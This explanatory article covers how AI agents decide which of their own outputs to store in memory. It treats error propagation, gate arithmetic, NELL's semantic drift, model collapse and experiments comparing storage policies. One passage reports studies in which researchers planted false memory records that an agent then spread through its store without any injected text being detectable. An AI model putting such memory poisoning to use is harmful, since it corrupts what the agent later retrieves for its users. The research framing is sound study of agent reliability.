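# Memory admission policies: which of its own outputs a learning AI system should store

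## How stored outputs feed back, and what an admission policy does

A memory admission policy is the rule by which an AI system decides which of its own outputs to keep for later use. Such policies apply to systems that learn without retraining. Most of these systems are agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task step by step, searching the web, running code or operating other software. The LLM stays as its developer trained it, but the agent adds saved items, called entries, to a store (also called its memory) that it searches whenever a new task arrives. An entry may be a fact from a conversation, a trajectory (the record of what the agent did and observed during one task), a lesson that the agent inferred from several trajectories, or a skill (a procedure, often a piece of code, that the agent can run again).

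An agent that stores a difficult database query it has worked out should not have to work it out again. But the agent writes the entry itself, usually before anyone knows whether the query is right, and a wrong entry looks just like a right one when the agent retrieves it.

The simplest policy, add-all, stores every output. The alternative is a gate, which stores only outputs that pass a check. Whether a gate is worth adding depends on how stored errors affect later outputs.

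### The loop

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) formalizes the cycle in a way that fits most systems of this kind. When a task arrives, the agent retrieves a limited number of entries from its store, commonly those whose original task most resembles the new one, and puts them into the prompt, the text from which the LLM works. It carries out the task, which yields a trajectory and an outcome, then appends the task, trajectory and outcome to the store as one record. Some agents also infer lessons from these records and store the lessons as further entries.

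No step in that cycle separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent that retrieves a wrong answer may repeat it, and if it stores the repetition, the store holds the mistake twice and a later search is more likely to retrieve it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this error propagation. In the three agents they studied, the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the new output resembled the retrieved output, and they trace error propagation to this pattern. The same pattern makes memory useful, because it lets an agent reuse its successes.

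A faulty lesson can also return indirectly. It influences the agent's actions during a task, the trajectory records those actions, and the agent may infer the same lesson when it later learns from that trajectory. Deleting the original lesson does not prevent this, because the trajectories it influenced are still stored. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but the associations do not establish that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

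None of this needs an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the researchers planted false records at the start, and the agent itself wrote every later one, in good faith, from what it had retrieved. A security tool that looks for injected text would find nothing to flag in the later records.

*StateWise* (2026) tests how much harm one bad memory entry can do. Across 150 cases, it compares the same agent when the relevant record is correct, contains an error, or is missing, with everything else held fixed. The single wrong record substantially impaired performance and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agent without information that the task required, which suggests that a good store needs to contain the right entries as well as exclude bad ones.

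### Chance errors and fixed errors

Suppose an assistant answers a question wrongly on 5% of runs. This is a stochastic error, one that the system makes on some runs and not on others. Without a store, a thousand runs give about fifty wrong answers, and no mistake affects the next run. If the assistant stores its answers and consults them, a mistake on the first run puts a wrong answer in the second run's prompt. The second run's chance of error then depends on how readily the LLM repeats what it reads.

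Chance variation of this kind is common. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) attributes it to random choices by the model, ambiguity in the task and complicated interactions with the environment. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports mixed outcomes across runs for 22.5% of model-task pairs in results from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero does not remove the variation, because the provider's servers batch and route requests differently each time, according to *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026). In that paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same pass-or-fail result in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2.

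However, three runs are too few to catch most of the rare errors that storage can make permanent. A task that goes wrong 5% of the time will come out right in all three about 86% of the time.

A systematic error, unlike a stochastic one, is a wrong answer that the system gives on every run. Storing such an error does little extra harm, since the system would have made it anyway, but systematic errors matter a great deal for the design of gates. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where fresh samples (fifteen in its experiments) all agree in meaning with the original wrong answer. A gate that reruns the task and checks for agreement can catch stochastic errors but will pass every self-consistent one.

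### A store with one retrieved entry

A small model, devised for this reference with invented numbers, shows how much the loop can increase a 5% error rate. The system faces the same question repeatedly, and each time it retrieves one stored entry at random. If the entry is correct, the system errs with probability 0.05. If the entry is false, it errs with probability *c*, the copy probability. The system stores every answer.

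Write *f* for the share of entries that are false. The chance that the next answer is wrong is then

*e* = 0.05 × (1 − *f*) + *c* × *f*.

The false share rises while *e* is larger than *f* and falls while *e* is smaller, so it settles where the two are equal:

*f* = 0.05 / (1 − *c* + 0.05).

The store ends up 11% false with *c* = 0.6 and 33% false with *c* = 0.9. In the second case, the system is wrong one time in three, compared with one time in twenty on its own.

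The store approaches that level slowly, because each new entry makes up a smaller fraction of the store as it grows. With *c* = 0.9, a store that starts with ten correct entries is on average about 17% false when it reaches a thousand entries, which is only halfway to that level, so a short trial could easily miss the problem.

The model captures the harm of memory but none of the benefit, because a correct entry does not lower the error rate below 5%. It also leaves out that real agents usually retrieve several entries at once. Chen and colleagues had models retrieve eight entries and found that the probability of copying rose with the number of false entries retrieved. Most of their runs ended with a store that was either mostly free of false entries or almost entirely false.

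### What a gate does to the odds

Now put a gate in front of the store. Two numbers describe it. The false-admit rate, *a*, is the share of bad candidates that it lets in, and recall, *r*, is the share of good candidates that it lets in. If a share *e* of candidates are bad, then per candidate the store gains *e* × *a* bad entries and (1 − *e*) × *r* good ones. Dividing the bad by the good gives

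odds that a stored entry is false = *e* / (1 − *e*) × *a* / *r*.

The term *e* / (1 − *e*) is the odds that a candidate is false. The term *a* / *r* is the odds factor, the number by which the gate multiplies those odds. In the long run the whole store has the composition of what enters it, so *f* / (1 − *f*) must equal the right-hand side, with *e* itself depending on *f* as before. Solving for *f* gives these long-run false shares:

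| Copy probability | Odds factor 0.5 | Odds factor 1 | Odds factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no copying) | 2.6% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.6 | 3.6% | 11% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 33% | 90% |

The top row shows a store without feedback, where halving or doubling the odds has roughly the expected effect. In the lower rows, feedback amplifies the effect of both good and bad gates. At a copy probability of 0.9, a gate that halves the odds reduces the false share from 33% to about 5%, while one that doubles them ruins the store.

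The middle column describes add-all, but it also describes any gate that rejects good and bad candidates at the same rate. Such a gate can reject many candidates without improving accuracy. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a gate that admits at random as a baseline. It kept 27.8% of the candidates worth storing, and 27.8% of what it stored was worth storing, so it lost nearly three quarters of the good candidates with no gain in accuracy.

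The odds factor does not measure how many good entries a gate discards. A gate with a recall of 0.9 and a false-admit rate of 0.45 has the same odds factor, 0.5, as a gate with a recall of 0.1 and a false-admit rate of 0.05. In the model, both gates lead to equally clean stores, but the stricter one discards nine in ten good entries.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that can be compared with this arithmetic. It tested an agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent must turn into database queries. The agent stored every attempt, the LLM graded its own work, and later prompts showed retrieved attempts with their grades. Attempts graded correct therefore correspond to admitted entries. The grader passed 76% of wrong attempts and 90% of right ones, an odds factor of 0.84. The agent erred on 32%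 of questions when none of the four retrieved attempts was a wrong one graded correct, and on 61% when all four were.

From these measurements, their equation, which has the same form as the one above, predicts that 45% of the trusted entries will be wrong. The actual figure was 42%, and a calculation without the feedback gives only 28%. The prediction is close, but its inputs come from the same run as the outcome, so this is more a check on the model's consistency than a forecast. With an odds factor of 1, the same equation gives 52%, so self-grading lowered this agent's share of wrong entries by at most seven percentage points.

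### What a gate can check against

A gate needs something to compare the candidate with, and its odds factor depends largely on what that is.

The natural way to check a fact taken from a document or conversation is to compare it with the source text. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) asks an LLM several times whether the source supports the candidate fact, and admits the fact if the average score is high enough. The gate reduced contamination on every benchmark tested, but it also rejected true facts that the source only implies. This kind of check doesn't work for a lesson or a skill, because there is no source passage to compare it with.

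Agents that act in an environment can judge their outputs by what happens, such as whether a test passes, a program crashes or a game is won. Asadolahi and colleagues tried a simple version on BIRD. They flagged a query if it failed to run, gave different results on two executions, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Of the flagged attempts, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all attempts. The checks missed many wrong queries that ran normally, but marking down the flagged attempts raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9% over two runs through the benchmark. The same agent without memory scored 52.4%.

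Another model can judge almost any kind of entry, which makes this method popular, but the evidence on its reliability is discouraging. On factual questions, Asadolahi and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. Having another developer's models regrade Haiku's answers helped little, because the stronger judges tended to make mistakes where Haiku had. When three of them agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A verifier that looked up outside evidence produced scores that correlated with the truth at 0.76, compared with 0.29 for the best single LLM judge. The study used one set of answers to hard questions, so the exact figures will not carry over to other tasks. But the problem probably will, because a judge that relies on the same sort of knowledge as the model that wrote the answer tends to miss the same errors.

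A person who knows the subject can supply the evidence that a model lacks, but human time is scarce, and even researchers tend to simulate human review. Xiong and colleagues' "human" gate compared outputs with the known correct answers. This is the best a reviewer could do, so it doesn't measure how well tired or hurried reviewers would perform.

The remaining option is to check the candidate against the store itself. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose rejecting any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts. Their framework is conceptual and untested, and they acknowledge its weak point, which is that when a user moves house, the gate will reject the new address because it contradicts the stored one. The danger is worse without a protected core. Chen and colleagues found that once most records were false, a gate requiring agreement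 with the existing records admitted the falsehood and rejected the truth, which is how an odds factor above 1 arises in practice.

Each of these checks also adds computation. In the BIRD agent, self-grading was one of three LLM calls per question. Lam and colleagues expect that checking every write could make an agent too slow for live use, and suggest moving part of the work to idle periods. Checks can also reject good entries. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which switching off an assistant's memory eliminated misleading use of memory but reduced accuracy on personalised tasks to 1.0%.

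### Admission apart from retrieval, deletion and retraining

Admission is one of several decisions about a memory store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats storing, retrieving, updating, summarising and discarding as five separate operations. A retrieval filter selects which stored entries reach the prompt for a given task, and it can hold back a stale or doubtful entry without deleting it. An admission policy determines whether an output is stored at all. Xiong and colleagues write this policy as a function that returns 1 to store an attempt and 0 to discard it.

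In an append-only store, a false entry that is admitted stays permanently, and later entries can only dilute it. If the system can delete or overwrite entries, errors last for a limited time. *RoMeRL* (2026) proves that if each update has at least some fixed probability of correcting a faulty entry, the average number of updates the fault lasts is at most one divided by that probability. If the probability is one in four, for example, the fault lasts at most four updates on average. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) derives a steady ratio of bad to good entries for an agent that deletes a bad entry when a check during reuse exposes the fault. Both results depend on the system recognising the error later, so it still has the problem of checking entries after it stores them.

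A developer who trains a model on text that earlier models wrote also feeds outputs back in, but the errors then end up in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, where nobody can find and delete a single false statement. Chen and colleagues also point to a statistical difference. Training averages over a whole body of text, while an agent answers from the few entries it happens to retrieve, so one unlucky retrieval can far more easily skew everything stored after it.

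## Earlier loops: the web reader NELL and models trained on generated text

Two kinds of system learned from their own output before LLM agents did. In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that extracted facts from web pages and used them to find more. Later, developers began training language models on text that earlier models had written. NELL resembles today's agents more closely because it kept its facts in a store where people could inspect and delete them.

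### How NELL admitted a belief

Researchers started NELL with a list of categories, such as cities and baked goods, and relations, such as which team plays which sport, along with 10 to 15 examples of each. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a run with 123 categories and 55 relations, in which four programs proposed new facts. The first learned which phrases tend to surround known examples ("mayor of" comes before cities) and searched 500 million web pages for other words in the same position. The second looked for web lists and tables that contained known examples. The third learned from the form of the words, so that a name ending in "Peak" counted as a likely mountain. The fourth inferred new relations from existing ones.

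Each proposal entered the store as a candidate with a probability attached. A separate component, the Knowledge Integrator, applied NELL's admission policy by promoting the best candidates to what the project called beliefs. The programs then retrained themselves on the enlarged set of beliefs.

A candidate could qualify in two ways. Either one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or several programs proposed it with less confidence. The program that learned from phrases calculated its probability as

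1 − 0.5^*c*,

where *c* is the number of learned phrases that had extracted the candidate. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give 0.94, so four were enough without support from any other program. The formula treats each phrase as a fresh piece of evidence that halves the remaining doubt. But NELL had learned those phrases from its own beliefs, and one bad belief could supply several of them.

The researchers also listed pairs of categories that cannot share members, such as athletes and cities. The Integrator rejected any candidate that already belonged to a category incompatible with the proposed one. For relations, it checked that each item was at least a candidate for the right category. The list also supplied negative examples for training, such as known cities for the athlete category, which filtered out phrases that were too general.

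These constraints were meant to prevent semantic drift, which *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran) describes as extracted terms moving away from the meaning of the original examples. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), a talk on NELL, gives an example that starts with cities. A learner picks up the phrase "live in" from Paris and Pittsburgh, and that phrase also extracts "denial". "Denial" then leads to the phrase "traits such as", which extracts "anxiety" and "selfishness". If the store already lists "denial" under a category incompatible with cities, the gate rejects it as a city and stops the chain at its first error.

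The talk also compares extraction with and without constraints after ten iterations. For categories, the phrase program alone reached 41% precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct), and the program for lists and tables reached 59%. The two programs together, with constraints, reached 90%. The combined version also required the two methods to agree, so the gain can't be attributed to mutual exclusion alone.

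Mutual exclusion checks a candidate only against what the store already contains, so it cannot reject a phrase that the store has not already placed in a conflicting category. If a phrase gets into the wrong category first, the rule keeps it out of the right one. The 2010 version of NELL never demoted a belief, so such a mistake was permanent unless a person corrected it.

### Falling precision and the cookies error

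After 67 days, NELL had promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run. The last column of this table shows the error rate in each sample multiplied by the number of promotions in that third.

| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Implied false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
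| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

NELL's overall precision was 74%. With samples of 100, each estimate could be off by as much as ten percentage points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is much larger. Carlson and colleagues say precision fell because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to learn further mistakes. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

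The decline was also uneven. In samples of 25, the relation between athletes and their teams scored 100% in all three periods, while card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero. The number of card games promoted rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Casino spam had filled the category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list".

Carlson and colleagues trace in detail an error that began with NELL's true belief that "cookies" are a baked good. The phrase program found the word in text about web browsers, learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods, and used that phrase to extract "persistent cookies". The program that looked at word forms gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so it supported the candidate too, and the Integrator promoted it. Both programs had learned from the same belief, so the promotion rule gave their agreement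 much more weight than it deserved.

*Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), a blog post quoting a New York Times report, describes how one of NELL's mistakes spread. After NELL classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good, it treated the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies" as evidence of how people write about baked goods. It then read "I deleted my files" and classified files as a baked good too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result an "avalanche of mistakes". NELL's constraints didn't stop it, apparently because the store lacked the facts about baked goods or the internet that would have exposed the conflict.

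### What human correction added

NELL ran unassisted for its first six months. Mitchell and colleagues report that from iteration 100 onwards, people spent about five minutes on each category or relation every ten iterations. At the first review, about three quarters of the 182 categories and relations needed little or no correction, and 45 needed a lot. The emotions category had begun with "shame" and "guilt" and by then held 2,636 entries. Recent additions included "policy relevance" and "practical assistance", and the phrases NELL used to find emotions included "browser with JavaScript".

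Nobody can check 2,636 entries in five minutes, so for badly drifted categories the reviewers deleted everything extracted after a chosen iteration and labelled a few negative examples. This discarded good entries along with bad ones, but it also removed later errors in the category that stemmed from earlier ones, which deleting a single entry would not have done. Because NELL retrained from its store, the deletions also changed what it would learn next. A chart in the talk shows precision falling from 0.90 to 0.71 and then recovering to 0.87, but it does not separate the effect of the corrections from that of other changes to the system.

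*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of NELL in which the programs could propose deletions as well as additions. By November 2014 the store held about 89 million beliefs, roughly 2 million of them at high confidence. Across 31 categories and relations, 85% of the ten most confident new predictions were correct, a figure that had risen gradually over the years. It covers only the best candidates, so it can't be compared directly with the 57% from 2010.

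People were still correcting NELL, giving it 85,088 items of negative feedback in 58 months. Nearly a third of all human feedback came between iterations 100 and 166. Precision was unusually high at the end of that period, then lower for several hundred iterations. Some errors persisted despite the feedback, including a strong belief that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", were positions in a sports team. According to the 2015 paper, the underlying problem is that a system learning by itself can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but not whether they are correct.

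### Model collapse, and what keeping the old data changes

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the next one's training data with its output. Rare material disappears first. Eventually the model's output resembles the original data very little and usually has much less variety.

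They describe the data for each new generation as a mixture:

α × output of the new model + β × data from the previous generation + γ × original data,

with α + β + γ = 1. The mathematical results concern the harshest case, in which each generation learns only from a sample of the previous one's output.

Chance alone is enough to cause collapse in that case. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand items, and the next model is trained on a thousand items drawn at random, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the phrase won't appear in the sample. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data will then never generate it again. If the process continues long enough with samples of fixed size, only one item will remain. The probability that a given item is the one left equals its original share, so a wrong answer that starts at 5% has a 5% chance of becoming the only answer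 and otherwise disappears.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles gave a perplexity of 34. When no original data was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

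In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that the severity of collapse depends on whether earlier data is discarded. They trained small language models on children's stories and generated a new dataset of the same size from each model. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when they replaced the old data with the new, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new data to the old, including the original stories.

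They prove a corresponding result for linear regression, where a model fits a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Let *T* be the number of examples added each round, σ² the variance of the noise in them and *n* the number of rounds. The test error is

with replacement: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

with accumulation: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With σ² = 1, *d* = 10 and *T* = 111, the first model has an error of 0.1. After ten rounds, the error is 1.0 with replacement and 0.155 with accumulation. After a hundred rounds, it is 10 with replacement and about 0.16 with accumulation.

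The terms shrink because round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training data, so its noise has less effect as *i* grows. The first term is the error of the first model. It never shrinks, because every later batch inherits it and accumulating data does not correct earlier errors.

More data alone didn't prevent the decline. When the researchers enlarged the dataset each round but filled it entirely with the latest model's output, performance still fell, though more slowly. Even with accumulation, the error in models that generate images of faces rose slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

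The share of false entries in the one-entry store described earlier also levels off, but at a copy probability of 0.9 it does so at one third, which is far too high.

### Training only on outputs that pass a check

Accumulation leaves the generated data as it is. A developer can also filter the data before training, which is the closest parallel to an admission policy. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applies a very simple filter. The model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning for each. The developer keeps the reasoning only if it ends in the known answer, trains the model on what remains, and repeats the process. In the notation of *Generative Reward Models* (2024), with *y* for the known answer and *ŷ* for the model's, the condition is

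keep the example if *ŷ* = *y*.

When the model gets a question wrong, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The developer adds that reasoning to the training data as well. The method improved results in both symbolic and everyday-language reasoning, but the initial model has to do better than chance. GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic.

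The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can pass. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the filter keeps 80% of the attempts, and a quarter of those contain bad reasoning. If a guess succeeds only one time in a hundred, that share drops below 1%. *STaR* reports this weakness for binary questions and leaves open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

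*STaR* also needs a set of questions with known answers, which an agent at work rarely has. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good an imperfect verifier must be. In their theory, a model labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share *p* wrong. A verifier keeps correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. These are the recall and the false-admit rate of a gate, so ψ/φ is its odds factor. A new classifier trains on whatever passes. With unlimited data it becomes perfectly accurate if

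*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the right answers if *p* is above that point.

Rearranging gives *p*ψ < (1 − *p*)φ, which means more than half of the kept examples must be correct. For example, if the model is wrong 60% of the time and has no verifier, ψ/φ is 1, the limit is 50%, and training fails. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct examples and 45% of wrong ones raises the limit to 67%, so training succeeds even though 43% of the kept examples are wrong.

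The theorem describes simple classifiers with infinite data, so perfect accuracy is an idealisation. The more practical experiments support the weaker claim that an imperfect filter can still help. Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, and allowed an error of up to 1%. Its ordinary answers were right 20.2% of the time. When it produced fifty candidates, accuracy was 60.4% if an outside check picked the best but only 19.2% if the model ranked them by its own confidence, so it could produce better answers than it could recognise. A stronger judge was not always better. In an experiment on news summaries written by Llama-2, selection by the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself.

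*EpiCaR* (2026) uses *STaR* as its main iterative baseline and describes it as an approach that puts accuracy first and often makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, much worse. If that is right, filtering for correct answers can make a model more accurate but its confidence less reliable. That would matter for any gate that relies on the model's own confidence, as NELL's did with its threshold of 0.9.

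### Why an agent's store needs a stricter gate

In the example with a 60% error rate, a training set with 43% wrong labels still produced a perfect classifier because most of the labels were correct. An agent doesn't have this protection because it reads only a few entries at a time. If 43% of the entries in its store are false, a single entry retrieved at random will be false 43% of the time, and a majority of eight random entries will be false about 22% of the time.

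Real retrieval also favours entries similar to the current task, and errors tend to cluster by subject. NELL's store was 74% correct overall, but none of the 25 card-game entries sampled from the last third of the run was correct. An agent that searched those later entries for help with a card game would find almost nothing true.

This also weakens the protection that accumulation provides. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, the noise from the hundredth round has little effect because that round supplies only 1% of the data. An entry's share of an agent's store doesn't limit its influence in this way. One entry in ten thousand may be the only example in the prompt if it is the closest match to the next task.

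The arithmetic of filtering carries over, but a gate has to meet a much higher standard. When 60% of candidates are wrong, any verifier with an odds factor below 0.67 satisfies Feng and colleagues' condition. To build a store in which only 5% of entries are false from the same candidates, a gate would need an odds factor of about 0.035, nineteen times lower, even before counting any errors that the agent copies from the store.

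## Three agents with and without a filter on what they store

Xiong and colleagues measured how much filtering what agents store changes their performance. They ran three agents on long series of tasks. Each agent started every run with the same store, and they changed only the rule for what it could add.

### The agents and the four policies

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code. It was given 2,392 questions about MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. For each question, it retrieved the four stored questions closest in meaning and their code.

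AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It worked through 2,000 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and retrieved only the most similar scene each time. A plan counted as a success if it stayed, on average, within 2.5 metres of the recorded path.

The CIC-IoT Agent looks for attacks on internet-connected devices. It uses measurements of network traffic to pick one of 34 categories, nearly all of them types of attack. It classified 1,200 cases and retrieved three earlier cases for each.

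In most experiments, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The health and intrusion agents began with 100 entries and the driving agent with 180, all from training data rather than the agents' own work.

The agent kept its starting store unchanged under the fixed policy and stored every attempt under add-all. The other two policies filtered attempts before storing them, one using a model and the other using an answer key.

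The model's gate took a different form for each agent. EHRAgent had no separate judge and stored an attempt if it declared the task complete. For driving, an LLM decided whether the planned path headed broadly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. It was told to accept small movements. It was not given the recorded path, so a safe plan could pass the gate and still count as a failure in the results. For intrusion, an LLM used the same traffic measurements as the agent to judge whether the agent's answer was correct.

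The strict gate checked each output against the answer key, which stood in for a careful human reviewer. It stored a driving plan if the plan met the 2.5-metre limit, and a health or intrusion attempt if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its text. Even this check can occasionally admit a wrong answer, such as 112 when the correct answer is 12, because "112" contains "12".

### Accuracy under each policy

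The table gives each agent's success rate over the whole run, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add-all | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Model as judge | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict check | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

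On health records and driving, the agents that stored everything did worse than the agents that learned nothing, despite having more than ten times as many entries. Their success rates stayed flat or fell as the run went on, while the success rates of agents with the strict gate kept rising.

With the model judge as the gate, the health-record agent was more than twice as accurate as when it added every attempt to its store, even though most of the entries it added were wrong. It added about 1,780 attempts but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added entries were wrong even if every correct attempt got in. That puts the gate's odds factor at 0.63 or higher. Feedback can amplify the effect of a weak gate, as in the model with one retrieved entry. It may also matter that this gate kept out the attempts the agent couldn't finish, since code that runs but gives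 a wrong answer can still show the agent which tables to search in a later attempt.

On the driving task, the model judge admitted 981 attempts and the strict gate admitted 998, but the two agents finished 14 points apart. The judge's agent finished 3.5 points below the agent with the fixed store, which did not learn.

The intrusion results are too close to rank. With 1,200 cases, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points between two equally good policies, and the largest gap in that column is 3.3. The model judge's loss on driving is only slightly larger than the roughly three points that chance could explain. Both estimates assume that one answer doesn't affect the next, which is false for an agent with a memory. An early mistake can influence much of a run, so repeated runs could differ by more than these estimates, and the published tables don't show how much results varied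 between runs.

### Better judges in the 2026 version

Xiong and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with further experiments in July 2026. Ida (2026) reproduces its main results in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group. The new version compares three model judges: GPT-4o-mini, the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1-mini after further training on 300 attempts labelled right or wrong.

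It also adds a synthetic agent, RegAgent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear function from a list of numbers. A prediction succeeds if it is within 1.0 of the true value. The researchers could compute every error exactly, so they simulated the three judges by admitting predictions with errors of up to 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The strict gate admitted only predictions with errors of up to 1.0.

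| Policy | Synthetic | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 67.53% | 16.75% | 40.11% | 71.50% |
| Add-all | 55.48% | 13.05% | 32.32% | 59.90% |
| GPT-4o-mini, or limit of 1.6 | 63.18% | 26.19% | 36.92% | 74.00% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, or limit of 1.4 | 65.78% | 32.21% | 40.01% | 68.80% |
| Trained judge, or limit of 1.2 | 67.35% | 34.66% | 47.37% | 79.50% |
| Strict check | 70.95% | 38.50% | 51.00% | 85.40% |

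In the synthetic column, raising the permitted error from 1.0 to 1.2 eliminated the benefit of learning, returning the success rate to that of the fixed store. Looser limits reduced the success rate further.

The trained judge's results are the most encouraging for a developer without an answer key. It beat the fixed store on all three practical tasks, by 18 points on health records and by 7 to 8 points on the other two. However, someone still has to label 300 attempts for each kind of task, and Ida questions whether that takes little effort where a correct answer is hard to define. Checking against a source text would avoid the labeling, but a new database query has no source text to check against.

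Using a stronger model as the judge helped less reliably than training the judge. On intrusion, GPT-4.1-mini did worse than both GPT-4o-mini and the fixed store.

On the intrusion task, the strict gate now scores 14 points higher than the fixed store, compared with 3 in the first version. But the fixed store's score also rose, from 60% to 71.5%, which is too much to be chance, so the two versions probably tested that agent under different conditions. The health and driving results barely changed, except those with the GPT-4o-mini judge on health records, and they are stronger evidence for a gate.

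### How errors pass from one task to the next

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by experience-following, their name for the tendency described earlier for similar tasks to lead to similar outputs. For health records, they tracked running averages of two measures: the similarity of questions by meaning, and the similarity of code according to a plagiarism detector. As a store grew, the agent found closer matches for each new task, and its outputs moved closer to the stored ones. Close matches went with high success under the strict gate, but success stayed low in stores with many errors, even when the matches were close.

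The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied from memory. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would also give similar outputs to similar inputs.

A second experiment, on driving, gives better evidence. The researchers kept the scenes that the agent had retrieved for each task but replaced the agent's stored paths with the recorded ones. Both versions of the agent therefore used the same earlier scenes, and only the quality of the paths differed, so any gap in performance measures the harm done by errors in the stored paths.

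Every policy that added entries showed a gap from the start. Under add-all and the model judge, the gap widened as the run continued, as one would expect if the agent was storing copies of its own mistakes. The corrected versions of these two policies performed about equally well even though one store was nearly twice the size of the other, so the errors in the entries mattered much more than the number of entries.

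Under the strict gate, the agent narrowed the gap with its corrected counterpart and overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. The counterpart's examples were error-free, but a recorded human path is only one acceptable way to drive, and some of the agent's own successful paths may have been better examples for it. Ida notes that nothing similar happened on the synthetic task, where the true answer is exact and an agent's own output can't improve on it.

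Bad entries also do harm when the agent stores nothing new. Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's starting store and blocked further additions, and performance dropped quickly within the first 500 tasks. These agents kept only records of attempts, so errors could spread only from one record to the next. When agents also store lessons, errors can spread indirectly through them, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction.

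### Deleting entries by use and by usefulness

An admission gate has to judge an attempt as soon as the agent finishes it, while a deletion rule can use evidence from later tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules, each combined with either the model judge or the strict gate.

One rule removes entries that the agent rarely uses. Let *R*(*t*) be the number of times the agent has retrieved an entry by task *t*, and let *t*′ be an earlier checkpoint. The agent deletes the entry if

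*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*′) ≤ α.

EHRAgent applied the rule every 200 tasks with α = 0, so it deleted any entry that no question had retrieved since the last checkpoint. Each question retrieves four entries, so at most 800 entries can survive a checkpoint. The other two agents applied the rule every 300 tasks and also deleted entries that they had retrieved only once.

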